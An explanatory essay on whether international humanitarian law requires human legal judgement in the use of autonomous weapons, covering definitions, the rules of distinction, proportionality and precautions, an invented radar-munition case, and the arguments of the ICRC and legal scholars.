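# Human legal judgement in the use of autonomous weapons

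## What an autonomous weapon does and which legal decisions its use requires

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Examples include sea mines, some of the guns that warships use against missiles, and some drones that circle over a battlefield until their sensors detect a target. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how belligerents use these weapons, as it does all others. It requires somebody to make a legal judgement about each attack, that is, to determine from the available facts whether the attack would be lawful.

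A soldier with a rifle usually has a particular target in view when judging whether an attack is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon acts before the machine selects a target, perhaps hours before. Many states and lawyers hold that humans must still make the legal judgement, so the weapon may act alone only within limits that a person has already judged lawful. The weak point of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency of people to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of their own search and assessment.

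Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The Group of Governmental Experts has worked on these weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva gave the group two more years but left open whether the resulting text will be binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

### From activation to strike

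The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, explains how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Once activated, the weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, the general pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. If the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes without anyone approving the match.

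A target profile describes a type of target rather than a particular tank or ship, so the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or precisely where and when. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe this as a shift in time, because the user decides to use force further in advance and relies on assumptions about what the circumstances will be when the weapon fires. They also explain that such weapons appeal to militaries because the weapons react faster than a person can and keep working where the enemy has cut communications.

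A weapon can be autonomous even if a human sets its target profile or can stop it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), says that a system still counts when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. The United States Department of Defense's definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes as the model of the standard view, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. An override is a human act that rejects, stops or changes what the machine proposes or is doing. Weapons that allow one still count because they can carry on without it.

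The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine has a pressure plate where a newer weapon has software. Its target profile is roughly anything heavy enough to trigger the plate, and its strike is the explosion. The ICRC treats mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1907, states agreed on rules for naval mines of this kind, some of which required mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. A mine that a soldier detonates on command is not autonomous, because the soldier chooses the target and the moment.

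Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that ships carry as a last defence, can detect and fire at an incoming missile on their own while an operator watches. Loitering munitions are small unmanned aircraft that carry a warhead, circle over an area and then dive into a target. Only some types select the target themselves, and an operator selects it for the rest. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an operator chose the target, because public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack, according to Anews.

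Lundgren and Wood find this standard definition too broad to be useful. They argue that, read literally, it covers combat dogs and even individual soldiers, and they propose a basic definition to which writers add qualifiers for the system they have in mind. They also object to very narrow definitions. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. States have also disputed the official wording for years, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 of them had agreed on a text that September.

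The broad definition suits the legal question better, because a commander may not know what a weapon will hit whether it is a mine or uses a neural network. Machine learning can make this problem worse, because people find its output harder to predict or explain.

### What falls outside the definition

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides what it fires at and when, even if it flies itself to the area. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous if only its navigation is autonomous, or if it merely "locks on" to a target that a person has already defined.

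The ICRC also does not count decision-support systems as autonomous weapons, meaning software that advises a person who then decides on the strike. The test is whether a person still has to act before the strike. A program that sifts drone footage and gives an officer a list of proposed targets is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if it uses the most advanced model available. A sea mine from 1907 is one, because it detonates without further action by the people who laid it. In practice the distinction can be slight, since an officer who approves every item on the list has acted but may have exercised little judgement.

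### The three rules

Three rules govern most of the legal decisions: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. States that never joined the treaty must follow the same rules under customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and their acceptance of that practice as binding. The last column gives each rule's number in the ICRC's study of customary law.

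| Rule | In plain words | Additional Protocol I | Customary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they directly take part in hostilities, and at military objectives | Articles 48, 51(2)–(3) and 52 | 1, 6 and 7 |
| Proportionality | Launch no attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 |
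| Precautions in attack | Verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Article 57 | 15 to 21 |

Distinction depends on what counts as a military objective, and Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warship meets this test by its nature, but a hotel meets it only while troops are sleeping there. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again, and has regained its protection, by the time the weapon strikes. People can also change status, and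 faster than objects do. A soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds leave him defenceless, is no longer a lawful target (Article 41). In cases of doubt, the Protocol presumes that persons, and objects that normally serve civilian purposes, are civilian.

Article 51(4) also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective. Under the ICRC's strict reading, a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it has made an indiscriminate attack.

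Proportionality is assessed on what the attacker could foresee before the attack, because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" military advantage. An attack can therefore be lawful even if civilians die, and one that by luck kills no civilians can still be unlawful. The assessment includes reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to people who depend on a power line that the blast cuts. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

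Unlike the other two rules, the rule on precautions requires attackers to take particular actions, some of which continue during the attack. They must do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in all the military and humanitarian circumstances at the time. Besides the duties in the table, attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may harm civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

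These rules govern "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The ICRC concludes that each strike by an autonomous weapon must satisfy the rules. This includes shots from a gun that only defends a ship.

### An invented case: six munitions and a square of ground

The following case and its numbers are invented. A commander is preparing an air raid on an area that the enemy protects with vehicle-mounted air-defence radars, which transmit for a while, then switch off and move. She sends six loitering munitions to circle for two hours over an area of 10 by 10 km. Each munition can strike once and has a receiver that picks up radar emissions. Its target profile describes the emissions of one type of military radar, and when the readings match the profile, the munition dives on the source. According to intelligence reports,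 several of these radars are in the area, but the commander does not know where they will be in an hour. The area also contains a main road and a few villages.

This case is relatively favourable to the use of an autonomous weapon. Military radars are military objectives by nature, and the ICRC regards such targets as carrying a significantly lower risk of a strike on a protected object than targets like the bus. The target profile also does not describe a human being, and the ICRC would prohibit outright an autonomous weapon whose profile did. The raid makes the proportionality assessment somewhat easier too. The ICRC's position paper discusses loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, and accepts that the attacker may value each strike in light of the attack as a whole. Destroying one radar may be worth little by itself but a great deal if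 it helps open a gap in the air defences. If the legal decisions prove hard even in this case, the weapon's use against more difficult targets will be no easier to justify.

### Who decides what, and when

People apply the law to these six munitions at six points, some of them years apart. In the ICRC's view, humans make the legal determination at each point and stay accountable for it, whatever technical tasks the machine performs.

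**Design.** Engineers and the ministry that commissions them make the first choices when they write the target profile and choose the sensor. The profile may not correspond to a military objective, the sensor may misread, the software or fuse may be unreliable, or the warhead may miss. For the radar munition, somebody has to find out whether the radar of an airport or a weather station would also match the profile. The designers also decide whether anyone can call a munition off. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where the design makes that impossible, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that switches it off.

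**Legal review.** Article 36 obliges each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC bases this duty on the treaty, but also calls reviews a critical tool for states outside it. Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use. They can approve the radar munition for open country and forbid it over cities, but they cannot approve a particular strike, because none has been proposed yet. They must also be able to predict what the weapon will do. If an update changes how the weapon selects targets, the state must review it again.

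**Mission planning.** Article 57 places its duties of verification and restraint on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", here the commander and her staff, with a legal adviser if she has one. They gather what information they reasonably can and keep it current until launch. They set the boundary, the two-hour limit and the maximum of six munitions. The GGE on LAWS draft also lists limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The planners must also consider whether this is the right weapon. According to the ICRC, the rule on precautions may oblige them to use a remotely operated munition if it could feasibly do the job and would reduce harm to civilians because an operator looks before each strike.

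**Activation.** The commander gives the order, and someone else, perhaps a sergeant, may press the button. Boulanin and colleagues found it unsettled whether one person or several are responsible for the decision to use such a weapon, and how their contributions combine. Activation is the last human act on which the strike depends, so the ICRC holds that the attack begins then, though it acknowledges that views differ on this. It concludes that whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike that could follow would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

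**Supervision.** Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the radar case, this falls to an operator at a console who sees where the munitions are and may also see a picture of what one of them is about to hit. The ICRC reports that human operators now watch almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. But if the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot intervene, and the outcome depends on what the planners assumed.

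**Inquiry afterwards.** When a strike goes wrong, commanders and military investigators, and in serious cases prosecutors and courts, have to establish what happened and who is responsible. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. Boulanin and colleagues make traceability one of three conditions for using these weapons lawfully, because nobody can assess people's responsibility for a weapon's operation and effects without being able to trace them back to those people. For the radar munitions, this requires records of which profile was on board, who drew the boundary and what the operator could see.

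Suppose that one of the six has hit something on the main road, and an investigator asks the commander what she judged to be lawful when she gave the order. She can name a type of radar, an area of 100 square kilometres, a period of two hours and a maximum of six strikes, but not the vehicle, the minute or the people who were driving past. A lorry at 50 km/h crosses the whole area in twelve minutes, so most of the traffic near the strike may not have been there when she gave the order. This raises the question of what a person has judged if she does not know which object the weapon will strike, or when.

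## The argument that legal judgement cannot be handed to a machine

In the ICRC's view, the commander in the radar case must have judged the strike lawful before she gave the order, although she could not know what it would hit, because nothing inside the munition could do the judging for her. The ICRC does not number its premises, but they come to this:

1. The rules on attacks bind persons, and the states and armed groups for which those persons act. They do not bind machines.
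2. To comply with the rules, somebody has to determine that the attack would be lawful.
3. That determination depends on the circumstances of the attack and on values, and no formula captures all of it.
4. A person cannot delegate the determination to a machine process.
5. An autonomous weapon strikes after the last human act.
6. Therefore an autonomous weapon may act only within limits that a person has already judged lawful.

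Hardly anybody disputes that the rules bind people, and the claim about the last human act just restates the definition of an autonomous weapon. The problem is the step between these two claims. Someone can accept that only people have duties under the law of armed conflict and still think that a person may fulfil those duties by switching on a machine that applies the rules well.

### Whom the rules bind

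States and armed groups are abstract entities, as the ICRC points out, and cannot check a target or call off an attack. Officers and soldiers do these things in their name, so the law takes effect only through what people decide and do. Some rules also refer to people explicitly. Article 57, for example, requires precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The US Department of Defense accepts this premise too, although it has little sympathy for the ICRC's conclusions. Its general counsel, Paul Ney, said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Yet under the department's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and not on weapons, since an inanimate object could not assume an obligation (quoted in Scharre, *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war*, 2018). The department revised the Manual in July 2023,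 but the amended paragraph on assessing information still addresses "Persons who plan, authorize or make other decisions in conducting attacks", according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute.

The agreement is more limited than it appears, though. The passage that Scharre quotes separates legal determinations, which the law does not require of weapons, from factual ones, which a weapon may be capable of making. It lists "whether to fire the weapon or to select and engage a target" among the factual ones. The ICRC treats whether an object is a military objective as part of the legal determination, for which it wants human judgement.

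This difference hardly matters for the radar munition. The commander has already judged that any radar of this type is a military objective, so the receiver only has to identify a signal as coming from one. Fact and law are harder to separate for the hotel that is a military objective only while troops sleep there. If a machine selected it as a target, that selection would settle the legal question as well as the factual one.

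The 2023 revision also lends some support to the claim that nobody can comply without determining that the attack is lawful. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* (2023) announced that the Manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. If protection is the default, an attacker who has determined nothing may not shoot. A gunner who fires blindly into a wood and happens to destroy a tank has broken the duty to verify the target, even though no civilian was harmed, so compliance depends on more than what the shell hits. However, the presumption does not settle whether a person must make the determination.

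### Judging an attack and answering for it

Scharre, a defence analyst in Washington, moves from the shared premise to the disputed one within two sentences. He writes that a person cannot delegate the obligation to a machine, and that she may delegate particular targeting functions but not the judgement about whether the attack is lawful. Machines have no obligations, so it follows that she cannot pass hers on to one, but the claim that she cannot delegate the judgement needs separate support.

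The ICRC has taken the same step. In the 2017 statement that Scharre quotes, it told governments that nobody can transfer the legal obligations, or accountability for them, to a machine. In the executive summary added to a later edition of its position paper, it says the same of the determinations themselves, which "cannot be delegated to machine processes". In the body of the paper, the ICRC is a little milder. It leaves technical tasks to machines and asks people to also assess whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

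A person who is legally responsible for an outcome does not always have to make the assessment behind it, but some duties require that too. A taxpayer owes the state a correct return. She may leave the calculations to software she does not understand, though she pays the penalty if it gets them wrong. A judge owes the parties his own decision. If he lets a program decide the case and signs the printout, he has failed in his duty even if the program was right.

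The premise that the law binds persons shows that a person is accountable for each strike. But the ICRC needs nearly everything else on its list to conclude that a person must have judged the strike lawful.

| Premise | Does "a person answers for the strike" depend on it? | Does "a person must have judged the strike lawful beforehand" depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules bind persons, not machines | Yes | Yes |
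| Complying requires a determination that the attack is lawful | No | Yes |
| The determination depends on context and values | No | Yes, as a reason against delegating it |
| A person cannot delegate the determination | No | Yes |
| The weapon strikes after the last human act | No | Yes, because this is why the judgement must come beforehand |

If the law required only that a person answer for the strike, the weapon could do all the assessing, and people could argue afterwards about who should pay compensation or go to prison. That would leave much of the law unused during combat. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, distinguishes the operational application of the rules, by which forces carry out their obligations during combat, from the adjudicative application, which serves prosecution and reparation. A duty that applied only in court would give no guidance to an officer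 planning a raid. This favours the ICRC only modestly, because an officer could also follow the instruction "use no weapon that applies the rules worse than your soldiers do".

The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. If the ICRC meant that machines are incapable of legal judgement, its claim would be about technology and might become outdated. If it meant that the commander stays responsible whatever she hands over, the Pentagon would agree. The argument works only if "cannot" means that she breaks the law when she relies on the machine's output instead of her own assessment.

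Armies do delegate legal judgement. A general leaves much of it to captains, who leave some of it to lieutenants. The 1987 commentary on the Additional Protocols accepts this and concludes that the high command must instruct even low-ranking personnel well enough for them to act correctly. But a lieutenant, unlike a munition, has legal duties of his own. He must make the judgement properly, and he can later explain how he made it. This difference is probably the best reason for treating machines differently from subordinates, and it does not depend on how good the munition's software is. It is not conclusive, because the general still has the whole duty, and using the munition might be a way to fulfil it.

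The ICRC's other reason is that the legal categories require "context-specific and values-based" assessments. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) quotes at length the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests why the vagueness of these categories may be useful. A commander who has to defend her decision later can appeal to her own experience and judgement, and others can contest it. Software that learns from examples needs somebody to label precisely which past attacks were proportionate, and Venkatasubramanian doubts that such labels can exist.

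Legal judgement involves values, but that alone is a weak reason to ban delegating it to machines, since a person can settle the values in advance. A commander may decide, for example, that destroying a radar never justifies a strike within 200 metres of a school, and software can then measure the distance. The difficulty arises when she has not foreseen something, such as a row of ambulances parked behind the radar, because she has then made no value judgement for the software to apply.

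### Whether better results would be enough

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, thinks the whole argument focuses on the wrong question. In *The human nature of international humanitarian law* (2018), he asks whether the law is meant to secure the "best protections possible" for the victims of war or the "best protections humanly possible". He imagines a weapon, linked to sensors all around a crowd, that can tell fighters from civilians more reliably than soldiers can. Under the first standard, it does not matter that no human applied the rule of distinction, because fewer civilians die. Under the second, states must give up the weapon and accept the additional deaths.

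Jensen accepts that no state may field a weapon that has not passed legal review, and he wants thorough tests to prove that the weapon can apply the law correctly. He also separates the legal question from forecasts about technology. Doubt that anyone will ever build such a weapon is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the law would forbid it.

In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, Jensen (2020) found no consensus among states on the legal role of human decisions, and concluded that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage a target. His article on precautions finds that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He also cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the human-centred reading as a product of the law's history and thinks it may have to change with the times.

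The lack of consensus among states is a weak argument against requiring human legal judgement. It would work against a claim that a new customary rule had emerged, since custom requires general practice. But the ICRC mostly claims that the treaty already contains the requirement, and a treaty keeps its meaning when its parties disagree about it. States have also not agreed that a machine's analysis is sufficient.

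Article 57 itself is the better test, and it makes the planner's duty look much more like the judge's than the taxpayer's. Paragraph 2(a) requires planners to verify the targets and to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters assumed that the same people weigh the harm and decide on the launch. A planner who leaves the weighing to the weapon has already decided to launch without knowing whether the harm would be excessive.

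Jensen answers from the drafting history. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase "those who plan or decide" was ambiguous and might burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden had similar worries. A large majority nevertheless wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat in which a junior commander must make very serious decisions. The delegates were arguing about rank, and nobody chose the phrase to exclude machines. Jensen adds that the phrase covers everyone in the chain of command, including those who order autonomous weapons into battle.

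This last point helps Jensen's opponents. If the officer who orders an autonomous weapon into battle decides upon an attack, she has to verify the targets and weigh the expected harm against the military advantage before she gives the order. Jensen could reply that she verifies the targets by choosing a weapon that checks them well. This is a fair reply for the duty to verify, because that duty extends only to what is feasible and attackers already rely on instruments. It works less well for the duty to refrain from deciding on an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm. That duty depends on what she could have expected when she decided, and a comparison the weapon makes an hour later cannot inform her decision.

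Other parts of Article 57 fit Jensen's argument better because they don't specify who must act. Paragraph 1 provides that "constant care shall be taken" to spare civilians, and under paragraph 2(b) an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once its unlawfulness becomes apparent. A munition that breaks off its dive when it detects a bus would seem to comply with paragraph 2(b). The objection that things become apparent only to people relies heavily on one word. Two other lawyers, Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, read the duty of constant care as a requirement on design and use, so that an autonomous aircraft, for example, should not crash into civilian property when it loses contact with its operator. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, places the duty on the people who plan and execute an operation, who may at no time ignore its effects on civilians. Jensen, one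 of the experts who wrote the manual, concludes that operators must ensure that an autonomous system can exercise constant care.

The wording therefore requires a person to judge the attack before launching it, but may well allow a machine to help stop it. This is enough to support the ICRC's conclusion that the weapon may act only within limits that a person has already judged lawful. It gives no reason to reject a weapon that checks again within those limits and holds its fire.

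Jensen's treatment of proportionality has a separate flaw. He calls the balancing of military advantage against civilian harm perhaps the most "human" part of the decision, but when he describes how a machine might do better, he judges it by whether it finds the attack that accomplishes the mission with the least civilian harm. A weapon could meet that standard and still violate the rule on proportionality, which sometimes forbids the mission altogether because even the least harmful way of carrying it out would kill too many civilians for the military advantage gained.

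Recent critics dispute the premise that better results would settle the matter. Bo (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, rejects both the "humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) narrative and the comparison between human and machine errors. An obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that people design, deploy and often supervise an autonomous weapon, so a commander normally chooses between two combinations of people and machines. If the sensors around Jensen's crowd are as good as he supposes, the commander can give their readings to a soldier. Jensen's case for leaving the soldier out then has to rest on speed, broken communications, or evidence that the soldier makes the result worse.

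Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, grants for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might produce more humane results, but still opposes them. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not oblige anybody to carry them out. A gunner who sees the crew of a radar vehicle asleep beside it may lawfully fire, but he may also spare them. A munition that strikes whatever matches its target profile removes that choice. Shany considers the human capacity to go beyond the strict letter of the law central to how the law regulates war. Jensen's measure does not capture this restraint, because it counts how often somebody applies the rules correctly, and both of the gunner's choices are correct.

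Shany's objection is chiefly an argument about what the law ought to protect. It would also apply to artillery, which the law allows, because a crew firing at coordinates 20 km away cannot see people and decide to spare them either. The objection is strongest where a weapon replaces someone who would have looked at the target.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that nearly every critique relies on the idea that "killer robots" are unacceptable because they are not human. He challenges both the moral versions of this idea and the prediction that machines will never be able to comply with the law. Shany's argument is vulnerable to that challenge because it depends on a human capacity. The argument from Article 57(2)(a) is less vulnerable because it depends on who has the duty and when that person must act, so it would hold even for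 a weapon with excellent judgement.

### Whether the machine decides anything

Jensen writes of weapons that make decisions, and so do many of his opponents. Tim McFarland, who studies the law on military technology, thinks this way of talking causes much of the confusion. His *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018) describes the core of an autonomous weapon as a computer running software that people wrote. People defined the decision processes in that software and, if the weapon learns, how it learns. Barring malfunctions, everything the weapon does follows from the software's instructions. A commander who uses one is therefore choosing a process that people specified earlier over a decision that someone makes during the attack, rather than a machine's decision over a human one.

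On this account, the commander in the radar case made the decision and the munition carried it out. McFarland concedes that the nature of the commander's decision may change with how much she leaves to the weapon. She may still be choosing individual targets, or she may be making a broader decision that resembles a policy.

This argument should reassure anyone who worries that responsibility will vanish. A commander cannot blame the munition for deciding wrongly, because it did not decide. The ICRC relies on the same point when it refuses to describe weapons as making a "decision" and insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

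If every strike by an autonomous weapon already carries out a human decision, a special rule requiring a human decision forbids nothing. McFarland draws roughly this conclusion. He argues that attackers may meet their obligations in some circumstances by relying on an autonomous weapon, while in others they may need a great deal of direct human involvement. In his view, control means taking whatever human or technical measures will keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent, and these may or may not include a person who can intervene. He mentions other reasons for insisting on a human role, including the dignity of the people under attack and the fear that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers stay at home. If those reasons persuade states, he thinks they should recognise a minimum human role as a requirement separate from control.

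McFarland's account is weakened by the word "human", which covers several people who may never have met. An engineer may have defined the target profile years before the commander switched the weapon on, and neither may have considered the lorry it hit. McFarland's earlier article, *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), finds that the legal challenge arises when developers program a system to make decisions that the law regulates, because control and responsibility then move from the traditional decision-makers towards those who develop and deploy the system. However, the engineer was not planning an attack when he wrote the profile, so it is hard to see how he could have verified the attack's targets or weighed its expected harm. His choices can inform a judgement about the attack only if the commander understands them well enough to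 make that judgement.

This is harder when the weapon can learn. A reader of McFarland's post objected that programmers cannot control what a machine learns after they have finished with it. The reply was that developers would have to constrain what the weapon could learn and verify the constraints in advance, although it remained open whether every significant new behaviour would require a new legal review. The ICRC is stricter and considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful whatever the target, if its behaviour can change during an attack in ways that the user did not foresee.

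McFarland has shown that a useful rule has to specify what the person knew and what she decided, not just that a human being made a decision. Scharre tries to do this by adding two conditions to the requirement of human judgement. The person needs enough information about the targets, the weapon, the surroundings and the context to judge the particular attack, and the weapon must be limited in space, time, possible targets and means of attack. He allows one attack to include many engagements, so that nobody has to approve every target, whereas the ICRC counts each target that the weapon engages as a separate attack. McFarland could accept Scharre's conditions as a description of when a commander may lawfully rely on the weapon, but whether states need a new treaty to establish them would remain in dispute.

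### Whether every strike needs a fresh decision

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti also argue for a prohibition, but they base it on the law that governs public authorities. They set out the argument in a working paper, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), and developed it in a book chapter, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016). Lieblich presented it to government experts meeting in Geneva in April 2016, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

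Lieblich is dissatisfied with both of the usual arguments about autonomous weapons. When people argue from results, either side can always imagine a machine good or bad enough to support its case. Those who argue from dignity have to accept that more people should die to avoid involving a machine, and they do not explain why ideas like due process belong in war. Lieblich tries to explain why they do.

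Most wars today, Lieblich observes, set a state against an armed group, often in territory that no accountable government protects. The attacking state can decide the fate of individuals there, much as a public authority does at home, so he argues that it takes on some of the same duties. One is the duty to exercise discretion, which means considering each case on its facts and with regard to the people it affects. An authority breaches this duty if it binds itself in advance to a fixed rule. Lieblich defends the duty on the grounds that respect for the individual requires somebody to consider her case, and that nobody can foresee a complicated world well enough to make good decisions without constant adjustment. He finds the same idea in the duty of constant care in the law of armed conflict, which on his reading lasts until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger.

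An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people programmed beforehand. Lieblich holds that as long as it lacks metacognition, the ability to reflect on its own reasoning, it can only apply discretion that somebody has restricted in advance. He therefore concludes that such weapons must not make the final decision to strike, even if the results would be reasonable under the rules on attacks.

Lieblich answers McFarland's kind of argument in advance. He says that crediting the programmers with the discretion concedes the problem, because they exercised it before there was a case to consider. The deploying commander's discretion does not help either, he argues. She either cannot predict what the weapon will do or can predict it exactly, in which case the weapon is too simple to satisfy the law's complex standards. If somebody can adjust the weapon up to the last minute, it may not be autonomous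 at all.

The radar munition avoids this dilemma because it is simple and fairly predictable, and it does not have to apply complex standards if the commander has chosen a target and a place that raise few complex questions. The ICRC proposes to make autonomous weapons lawful in this way, by limiting what they may strike and where. The usual definition counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, but Lieblich's remark about last-minute adjustment depends on a narrower definition. On his own terms, his objection should be weaker against a weapon with an attentive supervisor.

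The main objection to Lieblich and Benvenisti is that war is not administration. An authority at home acts under a legal order that it shares with the people it governs, who can usually ask for its reasons and go to court. A pilot does not govern the town below, and the enemy soldiers there are trying to shoot him down. Lieblich concedes that war was understood this way under older law. The Lieber Code, the Union army's 1863 instructions, classed the citizens of a hostile country as part of the enemy and subject to the hardships of war. Lieblich replies that modern wars are rarely fought between equals. But this limits his argument to unequal wars, and states preparing to fight each other are also interested in autonomous weapons.

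He supports this with an argument from equal treatment. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated data processing, and he doubts that a state which protects its own citizens in this way may expose foreign civilians to automated decisions about their lives. The comparison is suggestive, but a state may not bomb its own citizens in peacetime for a military advantage, while the law of armed conflict permits it to launch attacks that it expects will kill some foreign civilians.

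The argument also depends on administrative law being stricter about fixed rules than it is. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a leading English case on discretion, in which the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a general policy on grants, provided that it remained willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. By that standard, a commander may decide in advance to attack all radars of a certain type in a certain area, but she may not make it impossible for anyone to respond when a particular case turns out to be different. This would count far more against a munition that nobody can recall than against one that an operator is watching and can stop.

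Soldiers do not always consider the individual case either. A soldier who receives an order largely does not have to decide the matter again, and a gun crew given coordinates seldom knows who is there. If the officer's earlier discretion is enough for the crew, Lieblich has to explain why it is not enough for a munition. He could reply that the crew must refuse a manifestly unlawful order and may hear by radio that a school bus has stopped at the target. This difference is real, but it falls short of a duty to weigh every case up to the last moment.

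If Lieblich and Benvenisti were right, the arrangement that the ICRC defends would fail along with Jensen's, because judging a class of strikes in advance and then letting the weapon act is what they call binding discretion. But states have accepted by treaty that a person can sometimes judge in advance. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons regulates mines that may explode long after soldiers have laid them, and the ICRC notes that several rules which usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Lieblich and Benvenisti also do not reserve the judgement for human beings, because a machine with true discretion would satisfy their test.

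Lieblich extends the argument to deserts and the open sea, where only combatants may be present. He admits that if the law allows attacks on soldiers purely because of their status, there is little left to consider. But he thinks the moral case for killing soldiers depends at least partly on the threat they pose, and even under the traditional rules somebody has to notice when a soldier surrenders. This problem seldom arises with weapons aimed at radars but would arise constantly with weapons aimed at soldiers, about which the ICRC and Lieblich reach the same conclusion.

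## Which parts of the legal decision software can carry out

To spare a soldier who is surrendering, a weapon would need software that finds his raised hands in a camera image and then treats them as a surrender. Finding the hands is recognition, which compares sensor readings with a description written beforehand. Anyone at the scene could check the result by looking. Treating the gesture as a surrender is evaluation, which applies a legal standard to the circumstances. Deciding whether destroying an object offers a "definite" advantage, or whether expected civilian harm is "excessive", is also evaluation. Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about such questions.

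Autonomous weapons perform recognition when they compare sensor readings with a target profile, and lawyers disagree about how much of the legal decision this covers. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) argues that recognition covers most of the decision. Heller says the law uses opposing categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, and generally sorts people by what they visibly do. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic", and he thinks soldiers would break the rules far more often if complying required them to know what people were thinking. The ICRC considers the legal categories too dependent on context to be applied this way, and each side is right about some targets.

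### Five targets, from a warship to a surrendering soldier

| Target | What a sensor can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Warship | Engine noise, hull shape, course | Which state owns this ship, if several navies use the class |
| Air-defence radar on a vehicle | Radar emissions, the vehicle's shape | Which army owns it, and whether destroying it still helps the operation |
| Bridge or bus in temporary military use | The bridge or bus itself, traffic, perhaps uniforms | What the enemy intends to do with it |
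| Armed person | A rifle, clothing, movement | Membership of an armed group, or the reason for carrying the rifle |
| Person surrendering | Raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped weapon | What the gesture means, or whether someone lying still is unconscious |

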